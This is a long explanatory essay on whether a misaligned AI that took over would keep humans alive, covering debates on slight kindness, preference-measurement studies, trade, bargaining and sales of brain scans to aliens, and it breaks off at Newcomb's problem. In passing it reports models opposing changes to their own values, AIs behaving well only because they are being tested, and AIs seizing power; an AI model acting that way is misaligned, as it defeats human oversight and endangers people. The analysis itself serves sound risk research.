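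Ngo pointed out that real utilitarians have personal preferences as well as moral ones, and often act on the personal ones. Someone can believe that a world of happier beings would be better and still refuse to die for it or to kill their neighbours. Wei Dai, another participant, removed the conflict with other people by imagining that nearly all humans had become utilitarians and could replace themselves voluntarily. One reader found this much less repugnant because nobody would force the outcome on anyone else.

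An AI built to maximize welfare might have none of the personal preferences that restrain a human utilitarian. Its makers would also be risking everything on one moral theory and on their own ability to specify it. For utilitarians who find it hard to bind themselves psychologically, Shulman recommends visible steps instead, such as not seeking unaccountable power and transferring power to people with less radical views.

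## Whether an AI would be slightly kind

Christiano thinks a misaligned AI could easily have main goals that mean nothing to us and still care a little about what existing people want. A strict total utilitarian, by contrast, cares about welfare but gives no special weight to the people who happen to exist. Christiano calls the AI's concern for existing people kindness. Soares prefers *pseudokindness* because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. *Slight kindness* here means a very small willingness to help existing weak agents get what they want.

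Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would devote to it, so a slightly kind AI would set aside a small, fixed share. He doesn't think an AI that set aside a billionth would need to kill anyone. With only a trillionth, it might store people's minds and run them later.

### One example of an intelligent mind

In his 2023 debate with Soares, Christiano argues from humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know. He says people care a little about what weak agents want, even when those agents can do nothing for them. For example, people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, as well as enjoying the look of cows, which well-designed cow-shaped objects could provide. Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents.

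In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he converted these shares to dollars. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, a billionth is $100,000, and a millionth is $100 million. He thinks most societies would spend far more than $100 a year on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. A trillionth is a millionth of his minimum for humans, and he sees no good reason to be so confident of such a large gap. Evolution and training tend to remove traits that get in the way, but a trait that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources hardly gets in the way. Whether an AI has it will therefore depend on quirks of how minds form, which nobody understands well.

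An AI's preferences will probably also be messy, so there are many chances for one of them to be kind. Suppose an AI has a trillion small preferences, each controlling a trillionth of its resources, and each has a one-in-100-billion chance of being kind. If they are independent, the AI will have ten kind preferences on average, and its chance of having none is about one in 22,000. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all are kind or none are, the chance that any is kind is only one in 100 billion. They are presumably partly correlated, since one training process produces them all.

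Christiano adds that evolution was not aimed at making humans kind, whereas AIs learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers then train them to treat people well, or at least appear to.

Every species may think its own quirks are common. Christiano agrees that it would be a mistake to expect AIs to like art because we do, since we only ask about art because we happen to like it. But we would have reason to ask about kindness even if we weren't kind, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it.

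A single example can't support much confidence either way. Christiano thinks the arguments against AIs being kind could bring the chance of it down to 50% or somewhat lower, but that a chance near zero "seems like a joke".

### What a slightly kind AI would do with us

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on our preferences "in precisely the right way", existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks few of the many ways to care about weak agents turn out well for us. An AI might grant every wish, so that only the people who wished most carefully survived. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up.

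The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives more examples. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people, give them equal weight, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

Soares also thinks that an agent willing to satisfy others' preferences will often find a similar option it likes better. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather use the same $5 to satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. Similarly, he expects that people who met a young alien civilization would want to teach it friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted. An AI that liked humans might also want to improve them in its own way. In his reply to Christiano on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called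 it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expected such an AI to build an optimized imitation, which he counts as killing us.

Christiano answered that people who want to help someone usually ask first, and that if the aliens say they don't want to die, most people will try another kind of help. He allowed that some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but thought this unusual. Giving people a wonderful future may require a deep understanding of what they would want if they were wiser, but not killing them requires much less. Another participant asked why anyone worried about ruining the aliens wouldn't leave them alone.

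Soares's subtler concern was that people's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might agree to every step and still end up somewhere that would have horrified them at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy.

A reader of Greenblatt's essay described a case in which even humans might not respect what others want. Imagine a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality requires them to build a paperclip maximizer and let it turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would object strongly if we tried to stop them. The reader expected a significant faction of humanity to demand that we intervene by force.

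This is a good example of kindness overriding what its beneficiaries want, but the humans in it are trying to keep the children alive. It therefore gives more support to Soares's fear that an AI would change us than to his fear that it would kill us.

Soares said the debate had shifted him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit itself. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported odds of at least one in a thousand for this, but he hadn't settled on a final view. He also considered adding a footnote to his claim that everyone would die, saying that someone might later simulate the dead. In the supplement, published two years later, he and Yudkowsky still don't expect an AI to start caring about us in any of these ways.

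Christiano's requirement seems easier to meet, because an AI can notice that people object to being killed without understanding human flourishing. But it must also care about that objection, and an AI that likes humanlike things might not.

### Whether human kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky has a different reason for doubting that AIs will be kind. According to Christiano, he thinks human kindness came from a long list of accidents. On this view, our ancestors needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. The people around them were usually allies. They understood other people by imagining themselves in their position, and they had religions that treated morality as a fact. Evolution also had little time to remove their kindness after they became clever. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to put the chance of kindness at about 5% for aliens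 and close to zero for AIs made by machine learning.

Soares has made a similar case about empathy. People may use the same mental processes to model others as they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might model humans in an entirely different way from itself, and then imagining our pain would not hurt it. Besides kindness, a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read might also win allies.

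Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness look *less* unusual. Other species would have accidents of their own, some of which would also make them kind. If kindness is the sum of ten independent influences of similar size, it varies relative to its average only about a third as much as it would with one influence. If kindness instead needs all ten at once, and each has an even chance of being present, only one species in 1,024 would be kind. Christiano thinks the influences on Yudkowsky's list add up, and nothing on the list suggests that kindness needs every one of them.

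Christiano adds that AIs have comparable influences, such as the human writing they imitate. Yudkowsky expects these influences to misfire, as evolution's did when they gave us "ice cream and condoms". Evolution favoured nourishing food and children, but we came to want sweetness and sex. An AI whose makers rewarded kindness might likewise come to want something that only accompanied kindness in training. Christiano replies that human kindness survived the same kind of change in circumstances.

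But one of Yudkowsky's points partly persuaded Christiano. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. One reader came to think that the chance of aliens being kind was somewhat above 5%, but that AIs still probably wouldn't be kind. Yudkowsky reportedly reached a similar view, that kindness is fairly common among evolved creatures but almost absent from AIs trained by current methods.

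The disagreement is therefore mostly about what training does. Several people on LessWrong traced it to two views of how misalignment arises. In one, the AI learns a distorted version of what its makers wanted, and some concern for people probably survives the distortion. In the other, it learns an unrelated goal and behaves well only because it knows its makers are testing it, so its good behaviour in training is almost no evidence of whether it is kind.

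### Kindness after long reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that an AI's kindness would last even if training produced it. He thinks that ideas such as "existing", "agent" and "preference" will stop making sense when a mind far smarter than ours examines them, and he compares them to the idea of gods. People in an earlier age might have been shocked to hear that their descendants would do nothing for the gods in the sky. But the descendants changed because they no longer thought "gods" described anything they should care about, not because they had become callous.

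Habryka suspects that, after enough thought, he would not favor beings alive in 2022 over others who could exist. If an AI kept some concern for humanlike minds, he would expect it to prefer an ideal version of them. For a language model, that might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

Christiano pointed out that this is a prediction about people as well as AIs. If Habryka is right, humans who thought for long enough would also want to replace everyone now alive. Christiano doubted that humanity would lose even 99% of its kindness towards existing beings. He called the attitude utilitarian because it is impartial between existing and possible people. Habryka rejected the label. He meant that such ideas could diverge in thousands of ways, and that different minds would reach different conclusions.

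Greenblatt said he could imagine wanting to end his own life to free resources for something better. But he would be consenting to that, and he would probably still want to keep alive anyone who didn't consent. He also thought many people and aliens would make binding promises before they had finished reflecting.

The comparison with gods has a weakness. We stopped honouring the gods because we decided they didn't exist. A superintelligence might decide that "preference" is a crude word for what goes on in our heads, but we would still exist and object to how it treated us.

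Soares gives a more ordinary example of how reflection could go wrong. Suppose an AI is kind only when it can see a smiling human on its camera. On noticing this inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see or stop being kind altogether. Someone else in the debate replied that an AI can also influence how it reflects, so if it starts out caring about us, it won't pursue a line of self-improvement that it foresees ending in horror. This would help only if the AI could foresee the result, and in the danger Soares described to Christiano, every step looks fine.

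### Competition between AIs

Another commenter worried that if many AIs were building new AIs, even a very weak concern for humans might disappear after many generations. Some AIs would care about humans slightly more than others, and those best at seizing resources would leave the most successors.

Christiano's claim that selection hardly affects such small traits is true when the spending is steady. Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal and double in size every month, but one group spends a trillionth of its resources on humans before each doubling. After a thousand doublings, the group that spends on humans is only about a billionth smaller than the other.

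A pause is far more serious. If the kinder group stops growing for a month while it moves people into shelters, the other group will be twice its size from then on. If size determines how much of the universe each group gets, the kinder group's share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of the universe, about ten billion times what it would have lost with no competitor.

The commenter saw several ways around this. One AI might get so far ahead that it had no competition. Several AIs might agree not to race, since superintelligences should be able to see that racing is wasteful. A patient AI could grow as fast as any other and act on its kindness much later, once it was secure. But by then the people it cared about would be dead, unless it had stored their minds first.

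### Cows, horses and wild animals

Each side also appeals to how humans treat animals. When the imagined sceptic in *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that we haven't killed all the cows, Soares answers that we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful to us than a cow. Cow numbers might collapse if we learned to grow meat in laboratories. Horse numbers have fallen dramatically since cars replaced them, and those that remain are here because some people like them.

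Our treatment of farm animals is weak evidence about slight kindness, because we keep them for what they produce. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that their suffering is equally weak evidence of how an AI would treat us, because they suffer as a side effect of producing something people want, and a mature superintelligence would want nothing we could make.

One LessWrong commenter nevertheless argued from farming that a small preference for kindness does no good when a larger preference opposes it, since people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. This is a real danger if an AI has a particular plan for us or for the Earth. If it only wants more resources, the opposing preference is very weak, because sparing us would take a billionth of those resources or less. Most people who gave up meat would lose far more than a billionth of what they enjoy.

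Wild animals are a closer comparison. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that endangered species are mostly burdensome to save, because they do damage or because many people would have to work together to protect them. It suggests that people wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. One reader pointed to extinct species and to humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples. Another replied that people do devote some effort to endangered species, and that an AI that devoted a similar share of its resources to us would preserve us.

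Governments and charities almost certainly spend more than $100 million a year, a millionth of humanity's resources, on wild animals. But much of this money protects species, and most individual animals get nothing. An AI that cared about us in the same way might keep ten thousand people in a reserve to preserve humanity and let everyone else, more than 99.999% of people, die.

People also differ widely in their attitudes to animals. St Francis preached to the birds, while Spinoza thought we could use animals as we pleased. An AI that learned from all of us could have absorbed either attitude.

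### Measuring what language models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of existing AIs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, the researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce its choices. They gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the chance of choosing x over y as

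P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% if the two averages are equal, and about 84% if x's average is higher by one combined standard deviation.

Larger models fitted this formula better. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

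The preferences were mixed. Larger models were more opposed to AIs having coercive power. But OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. An AI like that might protect whatever attitude it already had toward humans, whether kind or indifferent.

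Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility often rose with the logarithm of a quantity, such as the number of lives saved. An AI that valued galaxies this way would spare us even if it cared about us only slightly. But GPT-4o also preferred money now to money later, much as people do. If it were as impatient for galaxies, slight kindness wouldn't be enough to make it wait for us. That test only covered delays of up to five years, though, and the model may only have been answering as a person would.

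Later work casts doubt on how coherent these preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argued that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the worse one before it. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply rise with size. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere across the seven versions counts as a failure.

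A language model's preferences also change with its task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some made while the model was writing something like a news article or a Reddit post. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a rate of ten lives for one could become four for one or twenty-five for one.

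Models also don't seem to try harder for what they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The consequence that depended on the work was sometimes one the model preferred and sometimes one it preferred less. Other language models judged the work without knowing which consequence was at stake, and found no reliable difference in quality.

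None of this can settle whether an AI would be slightly kind. A factor of 2.5 hardly matters when the dispute is over whether a share is a billionth or zero, and no such questionnaire could detect a preference that controls a trillionth of an AI's resources. The results fit Christiano's picture of messy preferences that include many human ones, but we can't infer from them which of those preferences would still guide an AI that had taken over the world.

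An AI might also fail to act on a preference it has. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from letting that knowledge affect the action. After a long struggle with an obstacle, a model may give little weight to consequences it could easily explain. The post also cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of its effect on later versions of themselves, so some consequences do influence them.

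### Greenblatt's estimate

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tries to put numbers on all this for the case where misaligned AIs have taken over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or locked in an industrial race:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

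or about 70%. There is also a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning a share above a thousandth, which he thinks lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might not want rapid growth at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of people, and adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that a high fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
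| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The probability in the last row applies only if industrial growth hasn't already killed everyone. The rows together give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity.

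The 85% includes both kindness and the chance that someone pays the AIs to spare us. In the comments, Greenblatt put slight kindness at roughly 50% and thought trade was somewhat more likely. If the two were independent, a 70% chance of trade would give 85%, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. With kindness alone, and the same 20% chance that it isn't enough, our chance of surviving the industrial growth would be only about 40%.

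A reader on Redwood's site shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that training would make AIs care about us at only about 1%. The reader thought that developers who could make an AI care about actual humans would probably have prevented the takeover too, and that a failed attempt would more likely lead to crude simulated humans who praised the AI all day. Greenblatt thinks a small preference of the right kind could appear without any serious effort, as it did in humans.

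Another commenter objected that if an AI's tiny motives matter, so do the strange ones among them. An AI might slightly want to make the Earth beautiful, or to fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant, and kill us in the process. Greenblatt replied that an AI could remake the Earth and still keep people alive with few extra resources.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI alters them without their consent so much that they become very different people, or in a way they would consider as bad as death. The warped humanity that Soares imagines would therefore mostly count as dead in Greenblatt's figures. Greenblatt puts the combined chance that such alteration or deliberate killing affects a high fraction of people at only 8%, whereas Soares thinks a weak preference about humans usually gets distorted.

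Soares responded on Twitter, welcoming Greenblatt's emphasis on their shared conclusion that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and at best leave humanity as "something like zoo animals". He repeated that an AI's other preferences would probably distort any weak preference about humans, and that keeping existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it. He also doubted that AIs were likely to make copies of people and sell them to aliens, which he took to be a large part of Greenblatt's case. He said most versions of that would involve something people would call death. But Greenblatt expects most survivors to keep their bodies, because moving people into shelters would take an AI little longer than scanning them.

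## What humans or other civilizations could pay

An AI with no kindness might still spare us if somebody paid it to. The payment would have to be worth more to the AI than what it lost by leaving us alone, though that loss might be small. Humans could try to buy their own survival with their work or by agreeing not to fight. If the AI later met another civilization, that civilization might pay for our survival instead.

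### Hotdogs and buns

People who expect an AI to trade with us often appeal to *comparative advantage*, a principle that economists trace to David Ricardo. It says that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In the Arnault essay, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
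|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

When they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Freedonia is better at making both, but especially buns. In the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Both countries therefore gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and here they trade at two.

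Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it assumes everyone continues to exist. In the example, Freedonia can trade with the Sylvanians or ignore them, but it can't get rid of them and take their land. Suppose it could, and that an hour of work needs the same amount of land in either country. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. Putting its own workers on Sylvania's land would give it 50 more hours of work, so it would do better to conquer Sylvania unless the conquest used up nearly all of that gain.

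Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Europeans who reached the Americas. They could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but Native Americans' work wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

He also compares trading work to an AI for sunlight to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie enough to pay $77, he won't if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI won't give us a planet's sunlight in exchange for work it can get done with less sunlight.

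### When wages no longer buy food

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds in *We Won’t be Missed* that when computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to do the same job.

A human's wage could be far too little to live on. Suppose an AI can do a person's job on 100 watts, as much as a human body uses. If its solar panels turn 20% of the light they receive into electricity, it needs 500 watts of sunlight, and it would never pay a human more than that for the same work. But a person who eats crops that turn 1% of their light into food needs 10,000 watts of sunlight, so the wage would buy at most a twentieth of the food the person needs. Comparative advantage still holds, since the AI and the person would both gain from the job if the person were going to be alive anyway.

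Something similar happened to horses. Canals and railways left them with plenty to do, but tractors and motor vehicles gradually became able to replace them at almost everything. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok reports that when he argued that AI would not make human labour worthless, many people responded by asking about the horses. Horses must have kept a comparative advantage over engines in something, but their numbers still fell. In Yudkowsky's words, it is "not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on".

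Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, humans can buy the machines that replace them, learn to operate them and vote for pensions. But property and voting rights protect people only while somebody upholds them, and an AI that has taken over might not.

Wages could fall below subsistence even without a takeover. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for a country's output:

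Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is aY/L. AIs that can do any job count as labour. If they multiply both labour and capital by n while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase would halve wages, and a billionfold increase would cut them to about an eighth.

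Better technology raises A, and Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years. But it can't do so forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He doesn't conclude that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

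### Are we more useful than ants?

The AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that ants could do a lot of work we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing off other insects and mending things in places we can't reach. She is replying to a common objection to the idea of trading with AIs, which is that we don't trade with ants.

Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip around 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, which is probably more than the weight of the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor. We would also gain if ants left our house in return for a plate of honey in the garden. We don't make these deals because we can't explain them to ants, but an AI could explain its deals to us.

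This is a good reason not to assume that weak creatures are useless to strong ones. But Grace concedes that we may eventually be less useful to an AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do many things that we can't. We also can't turn a colony's sugar into something that cleans better than the colony does. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that a sufficiently capable AI will take us apart once it can rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment. Ants could also offer to move from our house to the garden, but we couldn't offer to get out of an AI's way if it wanted every place we could go.

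The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for much longer than this suggests. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that AIs can get what they want by trading with us. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than humans at every job. If it is short of computer chips, it may still hire people to look after its servers, because any chips it used to run maintenance robots could be finding primes instead. People don't need chips to live, so the AI can pay them in things it has plenty of.

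If the AI is short of energy, the argument fails. Humans need energy too, and the AI would use less by doing the maintenance itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then want to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a very powerful AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and be short of chips again.

Human help could be useful to an AI that is still building its first factories. But a maximizing agent that could make as many chips as it liked would soon have more than it had energy to run, and it would then value the sunlight we depend on more than our help.

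### Paying by not fighting

Humans could also offer to give up control peacefully. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* expects AIs to compromise with us, arguing that war between rational, well-informed parties is usually more wasteful and riskier than trade.

Goldstein sets out a simple model behind this view in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose one side would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of whatever they are fighting over. The first side can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and the second can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so some peaceful division always gives both sides more than they expect from war. If the sides are evenly matched and the war would destroy 20%, each expects 40% from fighting and should accept any offer above that.

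Even if the AI were certain to win, it would leave us any share smaller than d, the share it would lose by fighting. If a war would delay its probes by two months, it would lose twice as much by fighting as by waiting a month to spare us. So people with no hope of winning could still keep the Earth, as long as the AI would lose more by fighting them than by sparing them.

The difficulty is getting the AI to keep its side of the deal. After people had surrendered, it could wait until it was able to kill them all without delaying its other plans. By then d would be almost zero, and so would the share it was willing to leave them. Salib and Goldstein agree that no contract could stop an AI from destroying humanity, since there would be no court left to hear the case. In a footnote they suggest a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. But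 this would deter the AI only until it learned how to disable the system.

War could also come sooner if both sides expect the AI to grow stronger. Suppose people have an even chance of winning this year but only a 1% chance next year, and a war would again destroy 20%. Fighting now gives them an expected 40%. If they wait, the AI can refuse to leave them more than about 21%. So they have a reason to attack now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack before they do. Goldstein adds that the two sides may misjudge their chances, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56%, and no division could satisfy both.

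Salib and Goldstein propose replacing one enormous bargain with many small ones. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5,000, and each ordinary contract gains both sides 3. After 1,667 contracts, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from a successful attack. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomized trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

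The model's result depends heavily on the AI's patience. If each contract is worth 0.06% less to the AI than the one before, the total value of the contracts never passes 5,000, however long they trade. The model also assumes that the attacker's gains end with the attack. Unlike the Israelis in the trial, an AI that could replace us with better workers would gain the 5,000 from attacking and then keep gaining from the workers.

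Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI with unlimited power would have no reason to cooperate with us, but reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before attacking became the better choice. It would need to win quickly, at almost no risk, and without giving people time to wreck what it wanted. Goldstein's model likewise excludes AIs dramatically stronger than us, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting us. The incentive to cooperate could therefore help prevent a takeover, but it would offer little protection after one.

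Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic about a world in which nobody needs human work. In *Life after work*, they expect people to live very well on investments and government payments even if wages collapse. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. They think that with trillions of digital workers, every human could live like a Qatari citizen or better.

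Qatar's citizens can rely on their pensions because their own state controls the police, the courts and the army. If the workers controlled all three, the citizens would have to hope that the workers wanted to keep paying. People who expect AIs to respect human property say that AIs might do so out of self-interest. Stealing from humans would weaken the laws that AIs rely on in dealing with one another, and an AI that expects newer models to overtake it might not want to set a precedent for robbing those who become obsolete.

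This could work if many AIs held power and none of them could safely ignore the rest. But they would also have to think of our property and theirs as part of the same system. European colonists, for example, enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from people they left out of that system.

The economist Garett Jones points out that the powerful already live alongside the weak and usually find it better to trade with them than to destroy them. *AGI and war* replies that people are currently the most valuable thing in the economy, so killing them would destroy most of what a conqueror could gain. People will no longer be so valuable once AIs can do their work.

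### Selling humanity to aliens

A civilization on another planet could be in a much better position than humans to offer the AI something in return for sparing humanity. It might be as powerful as the AI, and the AI would then have to trade for what the civilization had instead of taking it.

Before using up the Earth, the AI might keep some people alive or make detailed scans of their brains, so that it could sell them. Its probes would spread through space and, perhaps millions of years later, meet a civilization that cares what happened to us. The aliens would buy the people or the scans with something the AI values, such as matter it can turn into paperclips. They would then give the living people somewhere to live, and run the scans on computers or build new bodies for the people who were scanned.

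When Christiano challenged him in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that such a sale was plausible, though he later doubted that it was likely. Another participant wondered why aliens would be any more likely than the AI to want us in a zoo, then suggested that the reason might be that there are many aliens. If the AI met 500 civilizations and each had a 1% chance of caring about us, the chance that at least one did would be about 99% if those chances were independent, but still only 1% if the civilizations all reached the same moral conclusions.

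The AI doesn't have to be sure of finding a buyer. It gains by keeping us if

chance of a sale × payment > loss from keeping us

If the chance of a sale is 1%, the payment has to be more than a hundred times the AI's loss. A month's delay to keep people alive loses the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, so the buyer would have to pay the equivalent of 25 galaxies. By Greenblatt's rough figures for uploads, scanning everyone might take only two days, and the equivalent of two galaxies would be enough for that delay.

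A rich and kind civilization would have the resources for either. If it had 20 billion galaxies and spent a millionth of them on weak agents, a smaller share than Christiano expects of humanity, that would be 20,000 galaxies, although it might have many other species to help. A few such buyers could therefore be enough to save us.

An impatient AI would be much less interested in a distant payment. If it valued everything 0.001% less for each year of delay, a payment a million years from now would be worth about one part in 22,000 of its full value.

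The aliens would also have to care about us in particular, not only about happiness in general. A civilization of strict total utilitarians would rather use the 25 galaxies for new and happier minds. Ordinary morality gives special weight to people who already exist, but in the same discussion Greenblatt found that view somewhat implausible and doubted that it would survive long reflection. He listed the possibility that aliens or future AIs would abandon it as one reason a misaligned AI might kill nearly everyone.

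Even aliens who cared about us would have reasons to hesitate to pay for us. An AI that had read everything we ever wrote could invent people and sell them as survivors, so it might need to prove that its scans were genuine. And if civilizations were known to pay well for the victims of a takeover, an AI might create new victims to sell. Human governments worry about paying ransoms for the same reason.

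### Why scans would do

If the aliens will accept scans, the AI has little reason to leave the Earth alone. Scans don't need sunlight, food or guards, and the AI can carry copies on every probe to sell to the first buyer it meets. A living population would have to survive on Earth or in shelters until the sale, perhaps for millions of years, and the AI would have to bring the buyer here or carry people across space.

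Shulman objected that Soares had overlooked our scientific and trade value to an AI. For example, an AI might study us to help predict how other evolved species would behave. But scans of us would probably serve this purpose too, and might be easier to study.

The AI might not even scan everyone. If the aliens mainly wanted to know what humans were like, or to save our species from extinction, a few thousand people might satisfy them. The AI would keep the rest of us only if it expected the aliens to give it more in exchange for a larger number.

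Soares therefore thinks it is fair to say that we would die. In every future for humanity that he finds plausible, our bodies are destroyed, whatever happens to the scans afterwards. He doesn't feel he has to mention the chance that aliens will restore us each time he warns people about AI. He observes that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

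Greenblatt counts these cases differently. In his comments on Soares's post, he said he would not call it killing if the AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later. He thought the various stories about aliens were plausible enough that we should expect an AI to keep humans alive if doing so took very few resources.

Greenblatt and Soares could both be right about the same future. Suppose an AI scans everyone, dismantles the Earth and sells the scans to aliens a million years later. Greenblatt could say that most people had survived, at least if they would have accepted being scanned. Soares could say that everyone had died and that kind aliens had revived them. Most people would probably side with Soares if they heard about the plan beforehand, especially since the AI might never find a buyer.

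Whether the AI would keep people's bodies alive depends on what it expects the aliens to want. Some aliens might pay more for people whose lives had never been interrupted, as a collector pays more for an original than for a copy. Waiting a month instead of two days would lose the AI almost another quarter of a galaxy. If the chance of a sale were 1%, the AI would wait only if it expected living people to sell for at least 23 galaxies more than their scans.

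## Whether decision theory gives a reason to honour the reservation

Aliens who bought scans of us would have to meet the AI and hand over the payment. Some people think an AI could have a reason to spare us even if it never met anyone who would pay. It might keep a promise it made before it took power, even though nobody could enforce it any longer. Or it might spare us because of how civilizations far beyond its reach treat agents like it. Both possibilities depend on an unusual branch of decision theory.

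### Two boxes and a twin

In Newcomb's problem, you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already made her prediction. She put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and otherwise left it empty.

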